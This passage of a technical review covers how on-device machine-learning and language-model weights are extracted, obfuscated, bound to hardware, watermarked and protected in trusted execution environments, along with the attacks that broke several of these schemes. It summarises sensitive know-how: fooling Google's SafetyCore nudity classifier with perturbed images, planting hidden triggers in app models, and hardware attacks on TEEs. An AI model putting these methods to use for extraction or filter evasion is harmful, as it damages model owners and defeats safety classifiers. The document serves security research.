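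The 82.73% comes from a sample that favours copying, because Ren and colleagues left out apps that common tools could not unpack, and those presumably include the best defended ones.

Researchers have also managed to alter models inside apps, the fourth thing a provider may want to prevent. THEMIS replaced the models in 403 apps with watermarked versions, and 327 of the apps (81%) kept working and responded to the watermark as intended. Most of the apps evidently did not check whether their model was the original. Some of the others failed because they detected that they had been repackaged. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an earlier project that planted hidden triggers in the models of 54 out of 116 Android apps. In both cases, the altered model existed only in the researchers' own copy of the app, so an attacker who wanted to harm other users would have to persuade them to install that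 copy.

### Models inside the operating system

Two recent studies suggest that Google's and Apple's small models are not generally harder to copy than the models in other developers' apps, even though the two companies have far more control over their own system software than an app developer has over an app.

The first concerns SafetyCore, a service Google added to Android in November 2024. It checks images on the phone for nudity so that Google Messages can blur them and show a warning. In *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine report that they recovered the model, which the phone stored unencrypted.

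The three researchers wanted the model in order to fool it. Its weights let them calculate changes to an image, too small for a person to notice, that would push the model towards the wrong answer. They altered three harmless pictures and sent them to an Android phone, and Google Messages blurred all of them. They say the same method makes explicit pictures pass as harmless, but for ethical reasons they did not show any examples. All three researchers work for Skyld AI, a French company in this field, and may have a commercial interest in stressing the danger. The screenshots of the blurred pictures are still direct evidence that the method works on harmless pictures.

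The SafetyCore case shows why a company might want to protect a model that has little value to competitors. Android phones all have the same model, so a picture that fools an attacker's copy should fool everybody's phone. Google can send out a new model, which may stop the old pictures from working, but an attacker who can copy the new model can start again. The researchers also tried to use the weights to reconstruct the kind of images Google had used in training, but failed.

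The second study, by Agyemang and colleagues, is a census of Apple's system models for small, specific jobs, such as sorting text messages, predicting when to finish charging the battery, or listening for the word "Siri". The researchers collected 1,137 files and bundles from versions of Apple's software for iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple TV, and found readable weights in 368 (32%).

That agrees with what Apple has published about its system files, which it protects against changes but not against reading. However, the researchers checked only a sample of up to 64 kilobytes from each weight file to see whether it looked like ordinary decimal numbers. In 43 of the 281 weight files that passed, every number in the sample was identical. A long run of zeros would pass this test without being evidence of a readable model. Excluding those 43 files leaves 238 and reduces the amount of readable data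 from about 370 to 177 megabytes.

The test can also miss readable weights. Of the 1,137 items, 262 used quantisation, and some of these may contain readable weights outside the sampled portion. The researchers therefore regard 368 as a lower bound, which is hard to reconcile with their warning about the 43 files. The method probably supports no estimate more precise than "about a third". The total also includes many duplicates, because Apple uses the same models on several kinds of device. For example, all 22 models of one type on the iPad were exact copies of those on the iPhone.

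Agyemang and colleagues then examined 855 models in the compiled form that Apple's devices run, to see which they could get working. They converted 155 into a form that loads and gives answers on an ordinary Mac, and classed another 566 as working in Apple's native format without conversion. The remaining 134 failed. The researchers assumed, but did not check, that the converted models give the same answers on a Mac as on a phone.

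The researchers also tested whether an iPhone would detect a change to one of its models. On a jailbroken virtual iPhone, they altered 16 bytes of a model that helps decide which suggestions to show, which reversed its answer on 7 of 8 test inputs. The software raised no error. Restarting the device restored the original model, because the seal on the system files took effect again. That seal was the only barrier to altering these models that the researchers could find.

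Agyemang and colleagues sent Apple three reports. One described a model that crashes any app that tries to load it, and the other two concerned internal labels and a storage address that Apple had left in the files. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports, saying the crash "does not cross a security boundary". The researchers agree. None of the reports was about the readable weights, so we can't infer from Apple's reply what it thinks about people copying its models. But Apple ships many of them unencrypted, which suggests that it is not very worried about these particular ones.

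### Who gets studied, and what has actually been stolen

Most of this evidence comes from Android. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (Hu et al., 2023) explains that earlier researchers had neglected iPhone apps because their files are hard to get at and analyse. This neglect is mild evidence that Apple's restrictions slow people down. It also means the failure rates for Android apps may not apply to iPhone apps, whose developers have had Apple's own encryption option since 2020.

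Peculiarities in the Android samples make it unwise to read the figures from different years as a trend. About 88% of the apps with models in Sun and colleagues' survey came from the two Chinese stores, where encryption was more common than on Google Play. Another 109 apps had AI software but no model. They must have downloaded their models later, so the survey could not measure how well those models were protected. The researchers could also count only the models they recognised, and unprotected models in standard formats are the easiest to recognise.

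None of the surveys measured how many people have copied a model for gain. The closest thing to evidence is a by-product of Sun and colleagues' work. App makers who license a commercial model get a licence file, which usually ships inside the app. The researchers found 60 cases in which apps from different companies contained the same licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies. They think this probably indicates illegal use. The motive would be to avoid the licence fee, which at one supplier was between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for offline use. There could be innocent explanations, such as a contractor who builds apps for several clients. If it was theft, the thieves copied the licence and used the model as its maker intended, so they didn't need to extract any weights.

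None of these studies tested Gemini Nano or Apple's built-in language model, and the models they did test were much smaller. In 2018 the median model needed 2.47 MB of memory, and a 4 GB language model is roughly 1,600 times as large. A file of that size takes longer to copy but is no harder to read, and anyone who obtained a language model would know what it is for. They would still need the vocabulary that turns text into numbers, and software that can run the model's particular design.

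The success rates from the app surveys also don't measure how likely someone is to copy a language model that ships on millions of phones or computers. They average over thousands of obscure models, most of which nobody has tried to steal. A model on millions of devices attracts many more attempts, and only one has to succeed.

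## Can a model be made useless to anyone who copies it?

A developer can try to make copies of a model useless by obfuscating the model, or by binding it to one app or device so that it won't work elsewhere. Both methods can make theft harder, but the model still has to produce the right answers on a paying customer's device, and that customer may be the person trying to copy it.

### Scrambling the structure and the weights

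*ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that scrambles models in TensorFlow Lite, a Google format that many phone apps use. The tool replaces the name of each layer, which normally reveals what the layer does, with random letters. It moves the weights from the model file into the software library that runs the model. It also disguises the model's recorded structure and adds fake connections and layers that pass their input on unchanged. The developer ships the scrambled model with its own custom library, and the app gives exactly the same answers as before.

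Zhou and colleagues tried this on ten models. Four existing tools for reading model files each worked on nine or ten of the originals but on none of the scrambled versions. Scrambling made the models take about 1% longer to run and use about 20% more memory, and it added 3 to 60 MB to the software package, depending on the model. The researchers acknowledged that someone could still reconstruct a model from the library by hand, with a lot of work.

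A year later, the same lead researcher automated much of that work. In *DynaMO*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) observed scrambled models while they ran. The library has to load the correct weights to give the correct answers, so the researchers were able to recover 98.76% of the weights.

To counter this attack, DynaMO changes the weights in one layer and cancels the effect in a later one. If an input of 2 passes through a weight of 3 and then one of 5, the result is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. Halving the first weight and doubling the second gives 2 × 1.5 × 10, which is also 30, but neither original weight appears during the run. DynaMO picks such pairs at random throughout the model. With this defense in place, the same attack recovered only 52.52% of the weights.

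| Version (average of ten models) | Time for 1,000 inputs on a phone | Memory | Weights recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.9 seconds | 58.4 MB | – |
| ModelObfuscator | 74.3 seconds | 72.8 MB | 98.76% |
| DynaMO | 74.8 seconds | 74.8 MB | 52.52% |

DynaMO's models used 28.1% more memory than the originals, but most of that increase comes from the older scrambling, which DynaMO also applies.

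The fall to 52.52% is weak evidence of how hard the model is to steal, because the researchers had built the attack for the older scheme and did not report adapting it to the new one. More importantly, weights of 1.5 and 10 work just as well as 3 and 5, so a thief who copies the scrambled model together with its custom library can get the right answers without recovering any of the original weights. Scrambling mainly hinders people who want to understand the model, convert it to another format or retrain it.

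Newer schemes have gone through the same cycle of attack and repair. In September 2026, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* reported a weakness shared by several recent methods for disguising work that a TEE sends to a faster processor. It proposed a replacement but did not claim that the replacement was universally secure.

### Binding a model to an app or a device

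Binding protects better against a thief who copies everything, because the copy lacks something it needs to work. In their survey of phone AI, Huang and colleagues describe MMGuard, a 2021 tool that ties a model to one Android app. Android apps carry their developer's digital signature, and MMGuard derives a key from information about it. The tool then alters selected layers of the model so that they compute correctly only with that key. In another developer's app the key is different, so the model's predictions are useless. The original app also checks the model's hash when it starts, and stops if anyone has changed the model.

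MMGuard automatically protected 37 of the 43 apps its designers tried, and most of the failures involved models or operations it did not support. It slowed start-up by 50–69%, or 449 milliseconds on average, which most users would probably tolerate because it happens only when the app opens. Its weakness is that the phone generates the key, checks the hash and recovers the weights in code that the phone's owner can study and modify. Binding a model to its app also doesn't stop someone from making that app run the model on demand, as Ren and colleagues did with most of the apps they tried.

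Another approach is to remove a small but essential part of the model and keep it in protected hardware. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *NNSplitter*, tested this on an image classifier with more than 11 million weights. Changing 275 of them, about 0.002%, cut its accuracy to 10%, which is no better than guessing among the ten image categories in the test.

The TEE uses the positions and original values of the changed weights to correct the results for authorised users. The designers chose to change weights that were all close to one value, so the TEE needs to store only that value and 275 positions. By a rough calculation, that takes about a kilobyte. The ordinary processor can still do most of the computation.

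Zhou and colleagues found that retraining did not easily repair the damaged copy, but they assumed that the thief had little training data. They reasoned that someone with plenty of data could train a competing model and would not need to steal one. That is sensible for a small classifier but less so for a language model, because a thief might have plenty of suitable text and still be unable to afford training from scratch.

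*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) explores ways to tie models to the characteristics of particular chips. "Soft" locks let the model run on other hardware, but slowly or inaccurately, and undoing one takes about as much work as fine-tuning the model. "Hard" locks transform the weights using a fingerprint of the hardware, so the model fails completely without it. One fingerprint counts the clock cycles a graphics processor takes to add numbers repeatedly. It has at most about a million (2²⁰) possible values, and two different products built on the same chip gave the same result. It can therefore tie a model to a type of chip but not to one customer's computer.

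A physical unclonable function (PUF) uses tiny manufacturing differences to give each chip a response that other chips of the same design will not reproduce. The device can derive a key from this response when needed instead of storing it. Clifford and colleagues rated breaking such a lock as infeasible, but only for a thief who has the locked model without the hardware it is locked to. On a consumer device, the thief may own both. The researchers say that none of their locks provides security on its own, and that they aim to make unauthorised use inconvenient.

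Most consumer devices also lack a ready-made system of this kind. In November 2026, *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* still described binding a model to one device as a missing protection on unmodified hardware. Other designs require changes to the chip. *LLA* (2025) proposes AI processors with a secret key that unscrambles values inside a generative model, so the processor serves as the licence. *Tessera* (2026) ties the key to both a device and an app, and relies on a secure part of the chip to enforce this.

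*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025), a paper by two independent researchers, proposes hardware-bound licences for AI models on personal computers and office workstations. Under this scheme, the device first sends the model's vendor an attestation report. The vendor checks the report against the hardware maker's certificates, then encrypts the model's key so that only that device's protected hardware can unlock it. Someone who copies the encrypted model to another computer cannot open it, and copying the licence doesn't help, because it names the original device.

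This would stop casual copying between computers. But after unlocking the key, the device decrypts the weights and loads them into the software that runs the model. Vinjam and Narukulla specify that the decrypted weights never go to disk, but they don't specify that this software runs inside the protected hardware. Some of the computers they have in mind would meet the security requirement with a Trusted Platform Module, a component that stores keys and signs reports but cannot run a language model. On such a machine, the decrypted weights would end up in ordinary memory. A thief who copied them from there would not need the key, even though the vendor had bound it to one device.

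The most extreme form of binding, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), is to build the weights permanently into a chip's transistors. This leaves no separate model file to copy, but a company could then replace the model only by replacing the chip.

### When raising the cost is enough

All of these methods, except perhaps the last, have the same weakness. An authorised run has to reproduce the original model's answers, so the scrambled weights, keys and withheld values must be combined somewhere. Huang and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem for obfuscation, because what appears in memory during an authorised run can help an attacker recover the model. In their paper on THEMIS, the watermarking tool, Huang and colleagues call model theft "theoretically unsolvable" without system-level protection such as a TEE.

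An attacker can also work out a model's hidden weights from the results of its calculations. Suppose a neuron has two hidden weights and no bias, and the attacker can see its inputs and outputs. If the inputs 1 and 0 produce 7, and the inputs 0 and 1 produce 4, the weights must be 7 and 4. Recovering a whole network from its final answers is far harder, but protection that exposes the results of each layer gives an attacker much more information.

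This argument doesn't prove that binding always fails. The parts have to meet somewhere, but if they meet inside hardware that the owner cannot read, the protection is as strong as the hardware. The argument also doesn't account for the time and money an attack takes, which are sometimes enough to stop it.

Scrambling is most useful against people who collect models in bulk. The researchers who surveyed tens of thousands of apps relied on automatic tools, and a thief using similar tools would skip any model that took a specialist a week to recover. Scrambling may therefore be enough to protect the model in an obscure app.

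Technical protection is less useful for a popular model, because higher demand makes it easier for a thief to recover the cost of one successful attack. To use invented figures, if defeating the protection cost $50,000, a thief who sold copies to 10,000 people for $10 each would take in $100,000.

### What the theory rules out

Cryptographers have studied whether software alone could hide a program's workings from the person running it. *On White-box Cryptography and Obfuscation* (2008) informally defines their ideal, a virtual black box, as an obfuscated program that lets people do nothing they couldn't have done by sending inputs to the original and reading its outputs. If a company could obfuscate a language model this well, the copy on a phone would reveal no more about its weights than a chatbot on a server does.

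Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no general method can turn every program into a perfect black box. Their proof constructs programs that no obfuscator can protect. Roughly, such a program takes other programs as input and outputs a secret if it receives one that behaves like itself. Anyone with an obfuscated copy can get the secret by submitting that copy, but people who can only send questions to a server have no such program to submit.

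The proof needs only one family of such programs, as the survey *On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation* (2017) explains, so it does not show that neural networks are impossible to protect. Some simple programs can be made into black boxes. *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024) gives the example of point functions, which respond to a single secret input, like a password check.

Later work has extended the impossibility result. *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020) shows that storing the program as a quantum state does not get around it. *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) rules out strong forms of black-box obfuscation for a much broader class of programs, including all families of encryption algorithms, if a weaker kind of obfuscation is possible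 for every program. It is not obvious whether an image classifier or a language model belongs to that class.

The weaker kind, indistinguishability obfuscation, ensures that if two programs of similar size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell which one an obfuscated version came from. This does not guarantee that a model's weights stay hidden. *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* also describes the existing approaches as often too abstract to apply easily to real programs.

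Even if a perfect black box hid the model's weights, a thief could copy the whole box, run it on any computer and ask it unlimited questions, including those needed for distillation. Preventing this requires the model to depend on something the thief cannot copy, such as a secret inside a chip or a server that the company controls.

### Why homomorphic encryption does not solve the problem

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It is usually used to protect a customer's data. The customer encrypts a question, a company's server computes an encrypted answer, and only the customer has the key to read it. To protect a model on a phone, the company would instead encrypt the weights. The phone could still do the calculation, but the answer would be encrypted too, and only the company would have the key to read it.

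Suppose, as a toy example, that the company encrypts numbers by multiplying them by a secret key, 7, so a weight of 3 becomes 21. The phone multiplies 21 by an input of 4 and gets 84. Dividing 84 by 7 gives the correct answer, 12, but anyone who knows the key can also divide 21 by 7 and learn the weight. Real schemes are much more secure, but in the standard arrangement the key that decrypts the answer also decrypts the weights.

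If the key is on the phone, the owner may be able to find it and decrypt the model. If the company keeps the key, the phone has to send every answer to the company for decryption and can no longer work offline. The company would also have to check that the phone had sent an answer and not one of the encrypted weights.

The company needs a way to unlock answers and nothing else, and homomorphic encryption does not provide this by itself. Researchers have used it as one component of general-purpose obfuscation, but not as a substitute for obfuscation. It is also slow, and Clifford and colleagues judged in 2024 that it was still impractical for wide adoption.

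### Proving theft afterwards

If a company cannot stop people from copying its model, it may still be able to prove that they copied it. An app store could use a tool called THEMIS to watermark the models in the apps it distributes. THEMIS changes some of a model's weights so that it gives a chosen wrong answer whenever a picture contains a particular small pattern. If a rival's app makes the same mistake on pictures with that pattern, its model is probably a copy. The store can run this test without looking inside the rival's app.

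The researchers compared 100 watermarked models with 100 clean ones to decide how much evidence to require. Under the threshold they chose, a suspect model must give the chosen wrong answer for at least 40% of the marked pictures. In laboratory tests, their watermarked models did so for more than 80%.

The watermark lowered a model's accuracy by up to 12.76 percentage points when the store had no information about the categories the model recognised, but by less than one point when the researchers had plenty of suitable pictures.

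THEMIS's 81% success rate on real Google Play apps is the share of apps the researchers could mark. It does not measure how often they could prove theft. The failures included apps that resisted repackaging and apps with encrypted models that the researchers could not extract. An app store working with developers should be able to avoid both problems.

A thief may be able to remove the watermark. It survived three attacks that tried to extract a clean copy of the model, but the researchers did not test retraining or trimming the stolen model because the phone format does not support training. That is a weak reason to skip the test, since *ModelObfuscator* reports that people can convert unprotected models from the same format into one that supports training. Huang and colleagues say in their survey that a thief could also disrupt the evidence by converting the model or by having an app alter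 its inputs and outputs.

The watermark is also a deliberate flaw in the model. In one test, a skin-cancer app labelled a marked picture of melanoma as a vascular lesion. Anyone who learned the secret pattern could cause the same error in every customer's copy. Because the store gives every customer the same watermarked model, the watermark can link a stolen copy to the original app but cannot identify which customer copied it.

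## Can a model run in a protected part of the chip?

Running a model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps its weights unreadable even while the model is in use, which neither encryption nor scrambling can do alone. Most phones have a TEE. Researchers have run language models with up to 8 billion weights inside one at tolerable speeds, though only on development boards. Designs that send disguised weights to a faster processor outside the TEE have a poor security record. There is no public evidence that any major phone maker protects its main language model in either way.

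### The secure side of a phone

The TEE in most phones is Arm TrustZone. It divides the phone into a normal side, where the main operating system and the user's apps run, and a secure side, which has its own small operating system and a few trusted programs for jobs such as managing keys. Both sides use the same processor, which switches between them through a small trusted program called a monitor.

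Hardware enforces the division. According to *TZ-LLM*, a controller checks each attempt to access the phone's memory and blocks the normal side from any region marked as secure. TrustZone also assigns components such as the AI accelerator to one side or the other. Rooting the phone gives someone full control of the normal side, but not access to the secure memory.

The weights still have to reach the secure side without becoming readable on the way. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a common procedure in which the phone downloads the encrypted model and the company's server releases the key only after attestation. The key goes straight to the secure side, which decrypts the weights in protected memory. If the whole model runs in the TEE, the decrypted weights never leave it. After the key arrives, the phone can work offline. The hardware-bound licences proposed for PCs work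 similarly, but they can leave the decrypted weights in ordinary memory.

A TEE does not prevent distillation. Mao and colleagues aim only to keep the device's owner from learning more than the model's answers reveal, which would make the model about as hard to copy as one on a server.

### Why language models fit badly

The programs that normally run on the secure side are tiny. In 2019, VanNostrand and colleagues reported that trusted programs in one TEE system had about 7 MB of memory, while a small image classifier designed for phones needed 630 MB. A language model with 8 billion weights needs about 8 GB even at one byte per weight.

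A phone maker could permanently set aside 8 GB of memory for the secure side, but few phones have that much to spare. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *FlexServe* that a OnePlus 12 with 16 GB was using 8.83 GB right after starting up. That leaves about 7 GB, which is less than the model needs. When they reserved 8 GB on a test board, a database program on the normal side ran 43% slower.

The alternative is to take the memory only when the model needs it. But TrustZone can typically protect only eight regions of memory, and each has to be one unbroken stretch. Free memory on a running phone is scattered, so the operating system first has to move other programs' data out of the way. Clearing 8 GB this way took 6.44 seconds on the test board, compared with 0.56 seconds for an ordinary memory request of the same size.

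The other obstacle is access to the neural processing unit (NPU), the accelerator that lets phones run AI models quickly. Features such as photo editing and text recognition also need the NPU, so it usually stays on the normal side, and a model on the secure side has to run on the main processor. Wu and colleagues gave an 8-billion-weight model a prompt of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). The computation before the first word of the answer took 1.94 seconds on the NPU and 30.06 seconds on the main processor.

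*TZ-LLM* reports that processing a 512-token prompt takes 164 seconds on the main processor, plus 11.6 seconds to prepare the memory and load the model. The user would wait nearly three minutes for the first word.

### How TZ-LLM gets around this

TZ-LLM exploits the predictable order in which a language model uses its weights. The first layer needs only its own weights, so the phone can start calculating with those while it fetches the rest.

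The encrypted model is kept in ordinary storage. Its key is stored there too, encrypted with a second key that the hardware protects. The secure operating system decrypts the model's key only for the program that runs the model.

When a request arrives, the secure side has the main operating system allocate a block of memory next to those the secure side already holds. The main operating system clears the block and copies the next batch of encrypted weights into it. The secure side then cuts off the normal side's access to the block, and only then decrypts the weights. It also verifies them with checksums, in case a hostile operating system has supplied different data. Meanwhile, the processor runs whichever layers are ready.

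After the model answers, the secure side wipes the memory and gives it back, starting with the memory that held the last layers. If the phone has memory to spare, the secure side keeps the early layers loaded so that the next answer can start sooner.

TZ-LLM also has to share the NPU between the secure and normal sides. On the prototype's chip, the NPU's driver (the software that operates it) has an estimated 60,000 lines of code, including supporting code. Moving all of it to the secure side would bring in any flaws it contains. TZ-LLM instead leaves scheduling and power management in the normal driver and adds a secure driver of about 1,000 lines that only launches jobs and handles their completion.

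To use the NPU, the secure side puts a placeholder job in the normal queue. When the placeholder's turn comes, the secure driver cuts off the normal side's access to the NPU, waits for any unfinished job to end, and lets the NPU read the secure memory. The driver then runs the real job and returns the NPU to the normal side. It also checks that each job runs only once and in the right order, because an attacker who controls the main operating system might repeat or rearrange them.

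In tests on realistic tasks, this protection increased the average wait for the first word by 5.2–28.3%, depending on the model and the task, and slowed the output of later words by 1.3–4.9%. A one-second wait would become 1.05 to 1.28 seconds, and an answer that normally took ten more seconds to finish would take about 10.1 to 10.5.

Those percentages are relative to an unprotected model that the phone also has to load from storage. Compared with an unprotected model already in memory, the wait for the first word was up to 8.5 times as long. For 512-token prompts, it was only 13.0–18.9% longer, because the phone can load most of the weights while it processes a long prompt. Prompt length also mattered in the first comparison, where the added wait was 22.2–55.3% for 128-token prompts.

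On a phone that keeps its assistant loaded all day, the overhead of this protection would therefore be higher than the headline figures suggest. The measurements also come from a 16 GB development board, not a commercial phone.

### Other ways to keep the whole model inside

FlexServe addresses the same two problems with virtualisation, the technique that lets one computer behave like several. A small trusted monitor controls which pieces of memory the main operating system can read. The protected pieces need not be next to each other, so the system doesn't have to clear a long stretch of memory. The main operating system can still reclaim memory when other apps need it, but it cannot read what is stored there.

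Wu and colleagues report that FlexServe produced the first word 10.05 times sooner than a plain TrustZone design that used only the main processor, and 2.44 times sooner than an improved TrustZone design that could use the NPU. Both comparisons are with other protected designs, so they don't show that FlexServe is faster than an unprotected model. Ordinary apps kept 97.2% of their speed while the model was running.

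*TZ-LLM* rejects virtualisation. In the paper's own test, it slowed ordinary apps by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst whenever it was on. Wu and colleagues reduce this slowdown by switching virtualisation off when no protected model is running.

FlexServe also has a narrower aim than TZ-LLM. It assumes that the phone starts with a genuine operating system and that an attacker takes control of it later. This fits malicious software, but not an owner who can start the phone with a modified operating system.

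ASGARD, another virtualisation design, works on existing Arm chips and brings the accelerator inside the protected area. Its designers report almost no loss of speed, according to a summary in Security Boulevard (2026).

### Sending the work out in disguise

Many researchers gave up on fitting the whole model into a TEE and instead split the computation between the TEE and hardware outside it. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes this as the mainstream approach and still calls running an entire state-of-the-art language model inside a TEE impractical.

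The simplest split protects some of a model's layers and leaves the others readable. This is fast, but a thief can copy the unprotected layers and has to replace only the missing ones.

Slalom, an influential early design, kept the lighter operations in the TEE and sent the large multiplications to a graphics processor. It was designed to hide the data passing through the model and to check the graphics processor's work. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) points out that it did not hide the weights. Mao and colleagues say that it made an image classifier 14 times slower than without protection.

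Later designs disguise the weights before they leave the TEE. Suppose that a secret weight is 3. The TEE doubles it and adds 5, then gives the result, 11, to the fast processor. For an input of 4, the fast processor returns 4 × 11 = 44. The TEE knows the disguise, so it subtracts 4 × 5 and halves the remainder:

(44 − 20) / 2 = 12

This is the correct answer, 4 × 3, and the fast processor never had the 3.

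The disguise is useful only if removing it takes less work than the original calculation. A layer that takes 768 numbers in and gives 768 out has 768 × 768 weights, so it needs about 590,000 multiplications for each input. If the TEE added a different random number to every weight, the disguise would be very secure, but removing it would take another 590,000 multiplications, as many as the original calculation. Designers therefore give the disguise some regular structure, which reduces the work of removing it but may also help an attacker.

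Amulet disguises the entire model once, in advance. The fast processor then runs the whole inference, and each request needs only two exchanges with the TEE, one for the input and one for the output. Mao and colleagues found that inference took 2.8–4.8 times as long as with unprotected models, but was still 8–9 times faster than running everything in the TEE. They also give a mathematical argument that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the original weights.

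### How the disguises failed

Companies often build a private model by adjusting a public one with their own data, because training from scratch is expensive. This usually changes the weights only slightly. Most of the disguises that needed little computation shuffled or rescaled the weights. Wang and colleagues found that the disguised weights still resembled the public model's weights closely enough that they could recover the private weights by comparing the two.

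Wang and colleagues tested five such disguises on 12 combinations of model and task. An attacker with only the public model and a little data could train a rough imitation of the private model. The copies the researchers recovered from disguised weights were, on average, 1.64 to 1.68 times as accurate as that imitation, depending on the disguise. A copy of a completely unprotected model was 1.70 times as accurate, so the disguises gave almost no protection.

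Wang and colleagues proposed a repair called ArrowCloak. It treats each column of weights in a layer as one unit, w, and replaces it with

p × w + q × v

Here p and q are secret numbers chosen separately for each column, and v is a secret mask that all the columns in the layer share. ArrowCloak then shuffles the columns. Because the columns share v, the TEE multiplies the input by it only once. By a rough count, removing the disguise from the 768-by-768 layer takes 2,300 multiplications instead of 590,000.

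Against ArrowCloak, the same attack did only 1.10 times as well as the rough imitation. Inference took 42–50% longer with ArrowCloak than with Slalom. On an ordinary PC with an Intel processor, the largest model timed took 6.4 seconds with ArrowCloak, 4.3 with Slalom and 23.3 when the whole model ran in the TEE.

A year after this repair, in August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reported an attack that recovered usable models from weights ArrowCloak had disguised. The attack needed the public model but no queries to the private one. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39–99.54% of test inputs.

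Wang and colleagues had argued that recovering the weights protected by their scheme, ArrowCloak, amounted to solving "learning with errors", a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. Liu and colleagues showed that the argument ran in the wrong direction. A proof of security would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors. Wang and colleagues had only rewritten ArrowCloak to look like that problem, which does not rule out an easier way to break it.

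The weakness was the shared mask, which left a pattern across the whole layer. Using more masks helps. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of masks from 64 to 512 on a task that sorts sentences into positive and negative, the rebuilt model's agreement with the original fell from 95.53% to 48.05%, about the level expected by chance. But removing 512 masks from a 768-by-768 layer takes roughly 790,000 multiplications, more than the layer itself needs.

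### What a disguise can guarantee

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (September 2026) found that seven published obfuscation schemes all rely on some mixture of four operations: shuffling the columns, rescaling them, altering a few individual weights and adding a few shared masks. It proved that any practical combination of these operations, however long, can be rewritten as one standard formula. Adding more of these operations therefore produces another version of the same formula, which the paper showed can be broken.

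The researchers attacked five of the schemes, using the public model and no more than 1% of the original training data. The results for the newest two show how little the disguises added:

| What the attacker had | Average accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| The unprotected private model | 91.11% |
| The model disguised by LoRO | 90.63% |
| The model disguised by ArrowCloak | 90.33% |
| Only the public model and the same small amount of data | 62.51% |

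LoRO had looked attractive because it was fast. Xiong (2025) reported in *LoRO* that inference took 1.49 times as long as normal, compared with 112 times as long for a model running entirely in the TEE.

Using 1% of the data, a thief with a public model to compare against could repair the few hundred weights that NNSplitter changes. NNSplitter had assumed that a thief would have too little data to do this.

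The analysis proposed two new operations that mix columns and rows together, with overhead similar to ArrowCloak's. The same attack on models disguised this way produced copies that averaged about 62% accuracy, no better than working from the public model alone. But the researchers did not adapt their attack to the new disguise. ArrowCloak had also looked strong when its designers tested it only against the attack it was built to stop.

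The analysis did not include Amulet, so it does not affect Amulet's mathematical argument. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, describes a trade-off across the field in which the schemes with strong guarantees are slow and the efficient ones are insecure. It proposes another scheme that is meant to be both fast and secure.

The published attacks on ArrowCloak and its predecessors all depend on the attacker having a public model related to the private one. A company that trains a model from scratch and publishes nothing similar is much less exposed to them. The largest phone makers may do this, but many smaller firms adapt a public model for their apps, which leaves them exposed.

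### Attacks on the hardware itself

TZ-LLM and FlexServe both exclude physical attacks from their threat models. In autumn 2025, researchers published three low-cost physical attacks on the trusted execution environments in server processors. Battering RAM required less than $50 of equipment and WireTap about $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

Researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology developed the third attack, TEE.fail, which defeated newer server TEEs from Intel and AMD. Its equipment costs under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and, according to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), control of the core of its operating system. Those conditions are hard for an outsider attacking a data centre to meet, but someone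 attacking their own computer may meet both from the start.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that the TEE.fail researchers obtained secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines, and could use such keys to defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI processors. This seriously undermines any scheme that releases a model's key after attestation, because someone with a stolen attestation key can pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. The company would then send the model's key to a machine where the attacker can read everything.

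Neither chip maker treated the attack as a flaw it had to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix, because physical attacks are outside what the product is designed to resist. Intel (2025) already held the same position and said the research did not change it. After WireTap, customers were advised to keep their servers in physically secure places. That is reasonable for a data centre, but a company cannot do the same with a phone that belongs to the person it wants to keep out.

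None of the three attacks targeted a phone, so they do not show that similar equipment would work on one. But the server TEEs encrypt their memory, and *TZ-LLM* notes that TrustZone does not. If someone found a way to read a phone's memory directly, they would find the weights in usable form.

### Why phone makers seem not to use it

The best evidence about current phones is indirect. In March 2026, Wu and colleagues wrote that existing mobile devices always leave the NPU outside TrustZone. If they are right, no phone then on sale could have run its main language model inside TrustZone at full speed. But they don't list the phones they checked, and a maker could have changed its design since without announcing it. Neither Google nor Apple claims in its published security guides to hide its built-in model's weights from a phone's owner.

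Huawei has the clearest connection to this research. The TZ-LLM prototype runs on OpenHarmony and uses an open-source version of the TEE software in Huawei's commercial system. A fund bearing Huawei's name also paid for part of the work. This suggests that the company is interested, but not that it has put the design into a product.

Phone makers have not explained their choice, but a likely reason is that running a model in the protected part of the chip would make every user wait longer for answers and leave less memory for other apps, while benefiting only the company that owns the weights. The small models that fit on phones may not be valuable enough to justify those drawbacks. Microsoft, for example, has published the weights of the model it is about to build into Windows.

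The secure side also holds keys and checks that nobody has tampered with the operating system, so a flaw there could do more harm than a leaked model. TZ-LLM changes only about 100 lines of the secure operating system and confines the model and the new driver to separate areas. Running a language model there still requires adding far more code than the usual trusted programs need.

Better hardware would remove some of these objections. Server processors can already protect an entire virtual machine with gigabytes of memory, and some data-centre graphics processors have their own protection. Arm has designed a similar successor to TrustZone, called the Confidential Compute Architecture, but according to *TZ-LLM*, such hardware is not yet available in mobile devices.

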